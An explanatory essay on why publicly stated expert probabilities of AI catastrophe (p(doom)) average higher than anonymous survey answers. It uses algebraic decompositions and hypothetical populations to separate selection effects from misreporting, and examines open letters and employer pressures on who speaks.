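# Selection effects in comparing publicly voiced AI risk figures with anonymous surveys

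## Two sources of expert figures on AI catastrophe

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence have estimated the chance that it ends in catastrophe for humanity. Some give volunteered estimates, which they state under their own names in interviews, posts and essays, and which journalists and the editors of online lists then collect. Others give only anonymous estimates, which a survey organiser asks for and publishes without names. Volunteered estimates tend to be higher on average. People cite this difference, the observed gap, in a dispute about candour because it looks like a sign that experts say one thing in public and believe another.

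### What "p(doom)" means

The number is commonly called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term started in the rationalist community, an online circle with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to use it, in a 2009 comment, and newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. People never agreed on what counts as doom, by when, or on what assumptions, so two people with the same view of the future can give very different numbers.

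Some speakers use "doom" to mean human extinction. Others also include permanent disempowerment, where people survive but lose control over their future. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) limits the term to extinction through loss of control over superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which excludes extinction caused by people deliberately using AI to kill. Under that definition, it lists Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the training method behind ChatGPT, at 50%. But in 2023 Christiano himself put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of extinction at only about 20%.

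"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds in late 2025 and defined a catastrophic outcome as something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing an outcome that severe within five years, so these figures are not comparable to estimates of extinction risk.

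Time limits vary just as much. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports figures from three AI researchers. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The size of these figures doesn't show who is more pessimistic, because Hubinger could agree with Irving entirely and still give a lower figure for the next ten years. The time limit can also change when a figure is repeated. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes Hubinger's ten years to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

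Then there are the assumptions. If catastrophe can only come through human-level AI, the plain probability is a product:

P(doom) = P(human-level AI) × P(doom, given human-level AI)

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, estimated the risk of AI catastrophe at about 20%, based on several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would match human abilities within a decade. By a simple formula that divides the 20% by that 50%, he would have answered about 40% if the question had assumed human-level AI, even with the same beliefs.

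Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, has given two different figures. His own independent impression is more than 50%, but after weighing other people's opinions he gives 10–20%. *The three main doctrines* lists him at 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists him at 10–20%.

### The figures side by side

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists volunteered estimates from eleven named people, ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The estimates have a mean of about 41% and a median of 20%, counting ranges at their midpoints and bounds such as ">80%" at the stated number. The eleven were not drawn as a sample of any group, and they include Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, who are not AI researchers.

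The best-known anonymous estimates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its most quoted question is about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across all three versions of the question combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

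The 5% that commentators still quote is the median of the wave before.

| ESPAI wave | Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | General, no time limit | 10% | 18.3% |
| Autumn 2023 | General, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Autumn 2023 | Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The general figures for 2023 come from 1,321 answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on that wave, reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, writes in her *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the median was 5% or 10% for each of the three versions in 2023 and has never been lower than 5% in any wave. The typical anonymous answer to the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean moved by about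 two points.

The mean is well above the median because a minority of high answers pulls it up. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 language models, notes that individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. The anonymous answers therefore span about as wide a range as the public ones, and the two sets differ in where most of the answers fall. The observed gap between the survey and the eleven people named above is about 23 percentage points for the means and 10 for the medians. Both numbers are rough because the survey question includes disempowerment, while several of the eleven were estimating something else.

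### How people come to be in each set

Survey researchers have terms for describing how a set of answers can differ from the opinion it is supposed to represent. The reference population is the group a claim is about. For the latest ESPAI wave, that group is researchers who published in 2023 at six venues, five conferences and a journal. The sampling frame is the list the organisers use to reach people, in this case 19,874 email addresses. ESPAI's frame is reasonable for claims about publishing AI researchers but poorer for claims about people inside the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at those venues.

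Volunteered estimates have no sampling frame. Nobody drew up a list of experts and recorded which of them gave estimates, so nobody can count those who didn't.

Selection is any process that makes the people whose figures are visible hold different figures from the reference population. Nonresponse can cause it. Unit nonresponse occurs when an invited person never takes the survey, as happened with about nine in ten invitations in the latest wave. Item nonresponse, which is far rarer in ESPAI, occurs when a person takes the survey but skips a question. Missing answers don't bias an average as long as the people who don't respond hold the same views as those who do. The size of the bias depends on who doesn't respond and why, so a survey with a 10% response rate can be more accurate than one with a 60% rate.

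Misreporting occurs when a person gives a number other than the one they believe, perhaps to avoid trouble with an employer or to make an impression. It is the only one of these terms that concerns honesty. Sincere figures can still misrepresent a field if they come from people who don't represent it.

Anonymity is a remedy for misreporting, but people use the word loosely. In a strictly anonymous survey, nobody can link an answer to a name, including the organiser. In a confidential survey, the organiser can make the link but promises not to reveal it. ESPAI's organisers write to each researcher individually, send reminders and, as Grace describes, pay respondents (she mentions sending $50 to some 2,000 people). They therefore hold names and addresses at some stage, and if anyone can match those records to the answers, respondents have only confidentiality. The difference may not matter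 to a researcher who only wants to stay out of the newspapers, but it might matter to one who knows the organisers or worries about leaks. The term "anonymous estimate" covers answers from both kinds of survey, since neither publishes a name with the answer.

### Why waiting will not show who was right

Most forecasts can be checked against what happens. Weather forecasters who say "10%" hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked this way, because extinction could happen only once and nobody would survive to compare the forecast with the outcome.

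Humanity's survival would be surprisingly weak evidence about the accuracy of these estimates. Hubinger's estimate, read as exactly 10%, implies a 90% chance that humanity survives until his ten years end in September 2036. A sceptic's estimate of 1% implies a 99% chance. If humanity does survive, an observer who began with even odds between the two should favour the sceptic by about 52 to 48. Three years of survival would be stronger evidence against Williams's 70%, moving an observer who began with even odds between him and the sceptic to about 77 to 23 in the sceptic's favour. But Williams's figure assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it would no longer apply if either happened. Irving's 50% has no date, so there is no deadline by which to check it.

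Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, takes this as a reason to distrust such estimates altogether. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her as saying of scientific claims, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Hinton partly agrees. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it", in the same interview in which he called 10% within a decade not unreasonable.

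Grace also sees little reason to think the forecasts are reliable, but she defends them as evidence of what researchers believe. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a median of 5% or more shows that they were wrong, whether or not 5% is accurate. That seems correct, but the figures can only show what researchers think if the respondents answered sincerely and resemble other researchers.

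### Two readings of the gap

One interpretation is that public voices exaggerate. A frightening number draws attention, can sell a book, and may even make the product seem enormously powerful. Some critics see a stated p(doom) as a way to signal membership in a group that takes the danger seriously. According to this argument, researchers who answer a survey anonymously give lower figures because they have no audience to impress. Some insiders acknowledge that there is a motive. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes filmed interviews in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Surveys have been accused of exaggeration too, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how ESPAI framed its question.

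On the opposite reading, experts understate in public what they admit in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear to him privately. His post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), had drawn 24 million views. Some industry leaders are very guarded in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have each gone no further than "above zero". On this view, the revealing figure is the 51% of ESPAI respondents, about 760 people, who anonymously gave at least a 10% chance.

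If experts exaggerate in public, any one expert's public figure should be higher than their anonymous one; if they understate, it should be lower. A higher public average seems to support the charge of exaggeration. Coxon's side can answer that most people who soften their views never state a figure publicly, so their caution isn't reflected in the public average. Both readings could also be right, since some experts may exaggerate while others understate.

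Neither side has compared the same expert's public and survey figures, though. Each compares one group's public statements with another group's survey answers and treats the two groups as interchangeable. Differences between groups can produce a large gap even when both sets of figures come from surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, with a question adapted from ESPAI's. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the difference largely to the audience having chosen to attend, along with changes to the wording and answer format and more than two years of AI progress. This 34-point gap is about one and a half times the gap between the eleven public names and the latest ESPAI wave.

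## What the observed gap is made of

Some simple algebra shows how much of the observed gap can come from comparing different people. It uses four quantities for each expert in the reference population:

- A is the probability the expert would give in an anonymous survey.
- P is the probability the expert would give publicly, by name, to the same question on the same day.
- V is 1 if the expert speaks publicly, meaning that they state a figure, and 0 if not.
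- R is 1 if the expert answers the survey and 0 if not.

For an expert who never saw the survey, A is the answer they would have given. The same person can both speak publicly and respond to the survey, or do neither. An expert's reporting gap is P − A. E(A) is the mean of A over the whole reference population, and E(A | V=1) is its mean among speakers only.

### Splitting the gap

Someone who compares an online list with a survey has two means to work with:

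Observed gap = E(P | V=1) − E(A | R=1)

The two means differ in who answered and also in the setting in which they answered. What links them is a number that nobody has collected, the speakers' own anonymous mean, E(A | V=1). Subtracting it and adding it back changes nothing:

Observed gap = [E(P | V=1) − E(A | V=1)] + [E(A | V=1) − E(A | R=1)]

The left-hand bracket compares the same people in two settings, so it is the average reporting gap among speakers. The right-hand bracket compares two groups of people in one setting and has nothing to do with candour. Subtracting and adding E(A) in the same way splits that bracket into speaker selection, E(A | V=1) − E(A), and respondent selection, E(A | R=1) − E(A). The result is:

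**Observed gap = reporting gap among speakers + speaker selection − respondent selection**

Respondent selection has a minus sign because the survey mean is subtracted. If worried experts are more likely to answer the survey, the survey mean rises and the observed gap shrinks.

Speaker selection also has a compact formula. The speakers' anonymous mean is the sum of A over the speakers divided by the number of speakers, which is E(AV)/E(V). So:

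Speaker selection = E(AV)/E(V) − E(A) = [E(AV) − E(A)E(V)]/E(V) = Cov(A,V)/E(V)

Cov(A,V) is the covariance, which is positive when experts with higher anonymous figures are more likely to speak. E(V) is the share of experts who speak. Replacing V with R gives the formula for respondent selection.

Dividing by E(V) matters a great deal when few people speak. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of V is √(E(V)(1−E(V))), so the formula can also be written as:

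Speaker selection = correlation of A and V × standard deviation of A × √((1−E(V))/E(V))

Suppose that eleven of the 19,874 researchers on ESPAI's latest mailing list spoke publicly, and that anonymous answers had a standard deviation of 20 points. The square root would then be about 42, and a correlation of only 0.027 between opinion and speaking publicly would put the speakers' anonymous mean 23 points above everyone else's. That is about the size of the gap between the eleven public names and the latest ESPAI wave. The standard deviation is assumed, and some of the real eleven would not be on that mailing list, but the calculation shows roughly how weak a correlation could produce such a gap. Chance also matters with so few people, since the mean of eleven researchers drawn at random would typically differ from the true mean by about 6 points.

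### A thousand experts

In a hypothetical reference population of 1,000 experts, 900 are calm and put the risk at 5%, while 100 are alarmed and put it at 50%. The mean is 9.5%. Everyone answers the survey, so there is no respondent selection and the survey mean is also 9.5%.

If 1% of the calm experts and 20% of the alarmed ones speak publicly, for whatever reason, there are 9 calm speakers and 20 alarmed ones. If all 29 give the same figures they gave the survey, their mean is (9 × 5 + 20 × 50)/29, or 36.0%. The observed gap is then 26.5 points, all of it due to differences in who speaks.

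This result depends on how much more likely an alarmed expert is to speak than a calm one, not on the total number of speakers. If a tenth as many people in each group spoke, the expected mix would be the same.

| Alarmed experts' likelihood of speaking, relative to calm ones | Alarmed share of speakers | Speakers' mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2 times | 18% | 13.2% |
| 5 times | 36% | 21.1% |
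| 20 times | 69% | 36.0% |

Next, suppose the alarmed speakers tone it down and say 40% in public while still telling the survey 50%. The public mean falls to 29.1%, which is 19.6 points above the survey mean. An observer who took the higher public mean as a sign of exaggeration would have it backwards, because the only people who misreport are understating. In the terms of the identity:

19.6 = −6.9 (reporting gap among speakers) + 26.5 (speaker selection) − 0 (respondent selection)

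The alarmed speakers would have to go down to about 11.5%, less than a quarter of their anonymous figure, before the observed gap disappeared.

An observed gap of zero can be just as misleading. Keep the same 1,000 experts, but let 9 calm and 9 alarmed ones speak. Their anonymous mean is 27.5%, so speaker selection is +18.0 points. Let the alarmed speakers say 23% in public, which makes the reporting gap among speakers −13.5 points. Finally, let only some people answer the survey, 20% of the calm experts and 45% of the alarmed ones. The survey mean becomes 14.0%, which is 4.5 points too high. The public mean is also 14.0%:

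0 = −13.5 + 18.0 − 4.5

Half the speakers publicly give less than half of their anonymous figure, and both averages overstate the profession's real mean of 9.5%. Yet the two averages match exactly, so comparing them would not reveal either error.

The identity has three unknown terms and one observed number, so the observed gap alone cannot determine any of them. Whether the eleven people in the previous section, whose public mean was about 41%, understate or exaggerate their estimates depends on what they would have said anonymously (leaving aside for now that they were answering different questions). If their anonymous answers would have averaged 50%, they understate by 9 percentage points, and if 30%, they exaggerate by 11. ESPAI's mean of 18.3% is the same in both cases, because the reporting gap among speakers depends only on the speakers, and other people's survey answers can at best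 help someone guess it. It is quite possible that the eleven were sincere. In the latest wave, 26% of respondents, or nearly 400 people, anonymously gave at least 25%, and a list of eleven could easily come from people like them.

### Why medians don't work

This identity holds for means because the mean of the differences between two sets of answers equals the difference between their means. Medians don't have that property. Suppose three speakers would say 5%, 20% and 50% anonymously, and 10%, 15% and 55% in public. Two of the three go up by 5 points, so the median of their individual reporting gaps is +5. But the public median is 15% and the anonymous median is 20%, a difference of −5. A gap between medians can still be split into a chain of differences, but the part labelled "reporting" no longer describes what a typical speaker does, and the covariance formula no longer applies.

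Medians can also make selection look larger. In the first version of the 1,000-expert example, where everybody is honest, the survey median is 5% and the speakers' median is 50%, a gap of 45 points, compared with 26.5 for the means. In the real figures, the gap between medians is smaller, at about 10 points compared with 23 for the means. Commentators usually quote ESPAI's median. Subtracting it from the mean of public figures mixes two statistics, so the result has no clear interpretation.

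### When the question or the date differs

So far, P has been the public answer to the survey's own question on the day of the survey. Real public figures are rarely that. Call the figure an expert actually stated in public Q. The average of Q − P among the speakers is an extra term, and the full identity is:

**Observed gap = question-and-date term + reporting gap among speakers + speaker selection − respondent selection**

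In the example where the alarmed speakers would publicly answer 40%, suppose the survey question has no time limit but journalists ask about the next ten years. The alarmed speakers then answer 25%, and the calm ones still answer 5%. The question-and-date term is −10.3 points, and the observed gap falls from 19.6 to 9.3 without any change in who speaks or how candid they are.

Geoffrey Hinton's public figures show how hard this term is to determine. He has given 10–20% many times, but reports attach it to different outcomes. According to TechSpot, he gave it in 2025 as the chance that AI eventually takes control from humans. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes it as the chance that AI causes human extinction, and NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* describes it as the risk of catastrophic harm. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*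 (2026), a Chinese report on an interview he gave to the Guardian, gives it as the chance of extinction within the next few decades. These outcomes should not all have the same probability unless AI taking control nearly always leads to extinction, and soon. Some of the variation probably comes from journalists paraphrasing him, which would leave the exact question he was answering uncertain.

Dates also matter. 凤凰网 traces Hinton's first figure, about 10%, to 2023 and says he raised it a year later. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less. Someone whose timeline shortens this way could keep the same overall probability for years while their figure for "the next decade" rises steeply. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes him accepting a 10% chance that AI kills all humans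 within a decade, but comparing that figure with his older 10–20% can't show whether he has become less worried.

### Hinton's two figures

Hinton's own impression is that the risk is above 50%, but he reaches 10–20% after weighing other people's views. Neither the outcome nor the date explains this difference. In June 2024, in a filmed question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he said that his reason for not giving the higher figure was that other people thought the risk was lower.

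Both figures can be honest answers, one to "How likely does this look to you, going by your own reasoning?" and the other to "How likely is it, given that informed people disagree with you?" Someone who respects their colleagues will often give different numbers to the two questions, much as a doctor may be fairly sure of a diagnosis but become less confident after three colleagues disagree. ESPAI's main question doesn't specify which kind of estimate respondents should give. If Hinton wrote 50% in such a survey and said 15% on television, he would seem to understate the risk in public by 35 points, and if he did the reverse, he would seem to exaggerate it by the same amount. Neither gap would show that he had misreported his view, because he would have been answering different questions.

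The same ambiguity affects whole groups. In the example with 29 speakers and no misreporting, every expert might form a considered view by averaging their own impression with the profession's mean of 9.5%. The calm experts would then arrive at 7.25% and the alarmed ones at 29.75%. The mean over all 1,000 would stay at 9.5%, but the effect of speaker selection would be half as large as before. If the speakers state their own impressions in public while everyone gives the survey their considered view, the observed gap is again 26.5 points, half from speaker selection and half from the difference in questions.

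Hinton's lower figure may not come purely from weighing other people's views. In a June 2025 podcast transcript published by The Singju Post, he called it "just gut", based on the idea that people are still building these systems and are ingenious enough that they may find a way to make them safe. He also told NDTV Profit that it was more a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. These descriptions differ somewhat from the account he gave METR, though his colleagues' views may well have shaped his gut feeling. A sceptic could also take "I don't say that" as an admission that he softens his figure for the public, but he explained both numbers on camera, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide either. Only an anonymous answer to each question would show whether he softens either figure.

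The choice between Hinton's figures visibly changes the mean of a short list. Axios gives only the 10–20%. Replacing that range's midpoint of 15% with 50% would raise the mean for the eleven names from about 41% to about 44%, although Hinton's views would be the same.

### People who would never speak

A is easy to define for an expert who has spoken publicly, since someone could hand them the survey, but P is much harder to define for an expert who has never stated a figure publicly and never would. A researcher whose employer forbids comments to the press might say 30% if the company gave her permission, 10% if a reporter cornered her at a conference, and 50% after resigning. Her P therefore has no single value until someone specifies how she came to be speaking.

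The identity avoids this problem because it uses P only for people with V = 1. But many claims also cover the silent majority. "AI researchers are hiding their fears" is a claim about the average of P − A across the whole profession, which includes people whose P is hypothetical.

The two averages can differ considerably. In the example where the alarmed speakers say 40%, the reporting gap among speakers is −6.9 points. If the 80 silent alarmed experts would also say 40%, the reporting gap in the whole profession is −1.0, since 900 of the 1,000 are calm experts who don't shade their answers. If the 80 silent experts would instead say 10% when pressed, it is −3.4. The observed gap is 19.6 points either way, because the silent experts' public answers are not included in it.

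The choice of target changes how much of the gap counts as selection. Someone interested in the whole profession could compare the speakers' public mean with the public mean that all 1,000 experts would have. If every alarmed expert would say 40% publicly, that mean is 8.5%, and the 19.6-point gap splits into −1.0 for reporting and +20.6 for selection. The split based on speakers gives −6.9 and +26.5. Both are correct, but the profession-wide split needs public answers from the 971 experts who have never given one, so the split based on speakers is much easier to check.

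The right target depends on the question. A newspaper reader deciding whether to discount a named scientist's 50% needs to know the reporting gap among speakers, as does a critic who says that public voices exaggerate. Jacob Coxon's complaint that senior people soften their words for the press also concerns the reporting gap, but among a different group, many of whom talk to journalists without ever giving a number. Sam Altman's and Demis Hassabis's "above zero" is compatible with both 1% and 90%, so P − A cannot be calculated for either of them.

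After Coxon resigned, his colleagues' messages suggested that many people had held similar views without saying so publicly. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger describe an Anthropic group chat in which one employee wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and another that "Jacob took the group chat public." Suppose a member of that chat had long put the risk at 50% and now posted the figure under their own name. Their V would change from 0 to 1 and their A would stay the same. Enough posts like that would raise the public mean without anyone changing their mind or becoming more candid about a figure they had already given. But a few messages can't show how common such people are, and anyone in the chat who disagreed with Coxon may have kept quiet that week.

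Misreporting in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If half the speakers exaggerate by 10 points and the other half understate by 10, the reporting gap among speakers is zero even though all of them misreported.

### Whether an anonymous answer is a belief

It is tempting to treat A as what the expert really thinks. But A is only another answer, given in a different setting. If B is the expert's actual belief, then:

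P − A = (P − B) − (A − B)

The reporting gap equals the public distortion only if the anonymous answer is undistorted. Suppose an alarmed expert believes the risk is 60%, tells the survey 50% because she doesn't quite trust the promise of anonymity, and tells a journalist 40%. Her reporting gap is −10 points, but her public figure is 20 points below her belief. If she had told the survey 40% as well, her reporting gap would be zero, but her public figure would still be 20 points below her belief. Respondents may also round to the nearest ten, or give the answer they guess the organisers want. Even in a private chat, which seems closer to real belief, people care what their colleagues think of them.

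Some experts may not have a single number for B. Hinton, who thinks nobody knows how to estimate the risk, told the BBC, as 凤凰网 reports, that a figure as low as 1% would be foolish. In the podcast he called both near-certain safety and near-certain doom unreasonable, and said he didn't know where in between to put the probability. Someone in that position could defend a wide range of numbers, and the setting can influence which one they give. According to 凤凰网, Hinton told the Guardian that he wasn't making a prediction but trying to get across that something extremely serious could really happen, and he compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. If someone with that aim said 20% to a newspaper and ticked 10% in a survey, they would have a reporting gap of 10 points, and it would be hard to call either answer a lie.

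## Why some experts volunteer a figure and others do not

Experts choose whether to publish a probability of catastrophe. The choice, which may involve little thought, can be modelled as a threshold: an expert states a figure when they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Both probably depend on the figure, since saying 60% on the record has different consequences from saying 1%. If neither did, the experts who speak publicly would differ from the rest of the profession only by chance.

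With A again standing for an expert's anonymous estimate, and B and C for the benefit and cost of stating it, the expert speaks (V = 1) when:

B(A) > C(A)

Experts with the same anonymous estimate, A, still differ in temperament, job security and tolerance for journalists, so at any value of A some speak publicly and others don't. The share who speak is s(A). Speaker selection depends on the covariance of A and V (whether an expert speaks), which equals the covariance of A and s(A). If s(A) rises with A, the speakers' mean anonymous estimate is higher than the profession's, and if s(A) falls as A rises, it is lower. Very different motives can produce the same s(A), so we can't infer from it why people spoke.

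### Which way the selection runs

The simplest argument is that worried people want to warn others. A researcher who puts the risk at 30% may think that publicity could save lives. One who puts it at 0.1% has little to gain from saying so, and may never have worked out a number. Some sceptics, such as Heidy Khlaaf, reject the exercise itself. Because they name no probability, they don't lower the public average. Survey researchers put the question to people like this directly, so they can collect low figures that would never have reached a newspaper.

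Some people with low estimates do state them publicly, usually to rebut alarm. Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% is worth announcing mainly because other famous researchers have announced much higher ones. People with low estimates have more reason to speak as warnings become more prominent.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, argued that selection ran the other way. He was trying to explain why his own anonymous survey of people at AI safety organisations had come out more pessimistic than the public estimates that Michael Aird, another researcher, had collected. Aird had suggested, among several possibilities, that optimists might be unusually likely to publish a number. Bensinger guessed that this was a large factor, for these reasons:

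- Someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. He thought a similar pressure had led scientists to understate the danger of COVID in early 2020.
- A high figure might cause a panic, which could lead to bad regulation or even encourage countries to race. Pessimists might also fear being accused of causing one.
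- People treat "things carry on as usual" as the default, so anyone far from it has to spend more time defending themselves.
- People who trust society to handle AI well may also trust it to handle a public debate about AI well.

He added that chance could matter. If the first few people to publish happened to be optimists, they might encourage other optimists and discourage pessimists.

These arguments are plausible, but they were made after the fact to explain a single result. Aird himself noted that if pessimists share their estimates only anonymously, other anonymous surveys should also have produced high figures, but the three earlier ones he knew of had produced lower figures than Bensinger's.

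The risk of sounding like a crackpot also depends on what others are saying. In 2021 few well-known scientists had given a high figure. By 2026 Geoffrey Hinton had said publicly that his own impression was above 50%, so a researcher who says 30% can now point to a respected scientist with a higher figure. It's quite possible that safety researchers with higher figures were less likely to state them publicly in 2021, and that AI researchers with higher figures are more likely to do so today. Public figures are currently higher on average than those in anonymous surveys, which fits this account of today's AI researchers. The gap is only weak evidence for it, though, because the questions differ and journalists and editors also choose whose figures people see.

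Someone who feels pressure not to say 50% can say nothing, say 20%, or say "above zero". One participant in the 2021 discussion described giving uncharacteristically low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI to people who might be put off by high ones, and noticing only after two such conversations. In the identity, silence changes speaker selection and a softened number changes the reporting gap, so the same social pressure can affect both terms.

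### When both extremes speak

Alarmed experts may speak to warn and sceptics to rebut, while people in the middle have less reason to do either. In that case s(A) is U-shaped. The bottom of the U is hard to locate, since Hinton, for one, finds 10% frightening enough to talk about.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 experts, 400 are sceptics who put the risk at 1%, 500 are in the middle at 10%, and 100 are alarmed and put it at 60%. Everyone is honest, and 1% of the middle group gives a figure publicly in each case below.

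| Sceptics who speak | Alarmed experts who speak | Number of speakers | Speakers' mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 30 | 12.3% | 21.6 points |
| 5% | 10% | 35 | 19.1% | 26.0 points |
| 10% | 5% | 50 | 7.8% | 17.6 points |

The mean for all 1,000 experts is 11.4%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. In all three cases the public figures are more spread out than the profession's, but their mean can be higher, lower or about the same, depending on which extreme speaks publicly more often. The spread could also be narrower. If 20% of the sceptics and 5% of the alarmed experts spoke, sceptics would dominate the public figures and the standard deviation would fall to about 13.6 points.

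When both extremes are overrepresented among publicly voiced figures, a debate can look more polarised than the profession is, even if no one exaggerates. Knowing about this overrepresentation isn't enough to decide whether to adjust the public mean up or down.

### What a signature says

Experts can only sign an open letter or decline to. A sincere signature shows at most that the signer's estimate of the risk is high enough for them to accept the wording, and signers differ in how high that has to be.

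The best-known example is the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. The one-sentence statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, and so did Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who have publicly described the risk only as "above zero". Someone who believes the risk is 1% could also sign sincerely, since a 1% chance of extinction would be enormous compared with most dangers governments plan for.

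The organisers wrote in an accompanying text that people still found it difficult to speak up about extreme risks from AI, and that they wanted to change this. They verified signers through their work email addresses and published only names that met a bar they had set. Their description of the process mentions no anonymous option. The published list therefore includes only some of the people who signed, who were themselves only some of those who agreed. There is also no clear group from which to calculate the share who signed, because the signatories included philosophers, politicians and the musician Grimes.

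*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter by employees of frontier AI companies, is easier to analyse because only a limited group could sign it. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They write of "a real risk" that AI advances beyond human understanding or control, but they give no figure. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, counted over 1,100 signers from nearly a dozen firms at its launch on 28 July. The total had reached 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it.

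This letter allowed anonymous signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on launch day, shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, who made up about 24% of the total. Presumably, at least some of the 267 would have signed publicly if not for the downsides of being named.

Evan Hubinger, who estimates the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and Marcus Williams, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, both signed the letter by name, but their signatures don't show this difference. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk, because the letter asks only for preparation. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote in his comment on the letter that survival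 depended on coordinating to slow the race.

thezvi also reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures at three companies by their staff numbers on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

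The Google row is unreliable because its signers include at least one person from Google Cloud, whereas the staff figure appears to cover only DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Dividing the number of signers by that figure gives about 0.1%. None of these denominators is limited to experts, since recruiters and salespeople could also sign.

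Some of the other 96% may also have been worried. An employee who didn't sign may have seen little risk, but may instead have never seen the letter, distrusted the US government, thought the request too weak, or not wanted their name on a list. The number of signatures would be the same if half the staff at the three companies agreed with the letter and about 8% of those signed, or if only a tenth agreed and about 42% of those signed.

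Signing also depends on who else has signed. Imagine ten researchers at one company who all put the risk at 30%. One will speak regardless, the next will speak once one colleague has, the next once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the first researcher leaves for another job, none of the other nine speaks, although their beliefs haven't changed. Some organisers try to trigger this effect. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

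### Employers, departures and careers

Employers can make it harder or easier for experts to speak publicly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about the dangers of AI, and six withheld their names, as The Hill reported. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone except the companies. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

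Agreements like these probably silence alarmed employees more than calm ones, because high estimates are more embarrassing to the company. If a researcher tells a reporter that the risk is 50% rather than 1%, people are likely to ask why the company is still building the technology.

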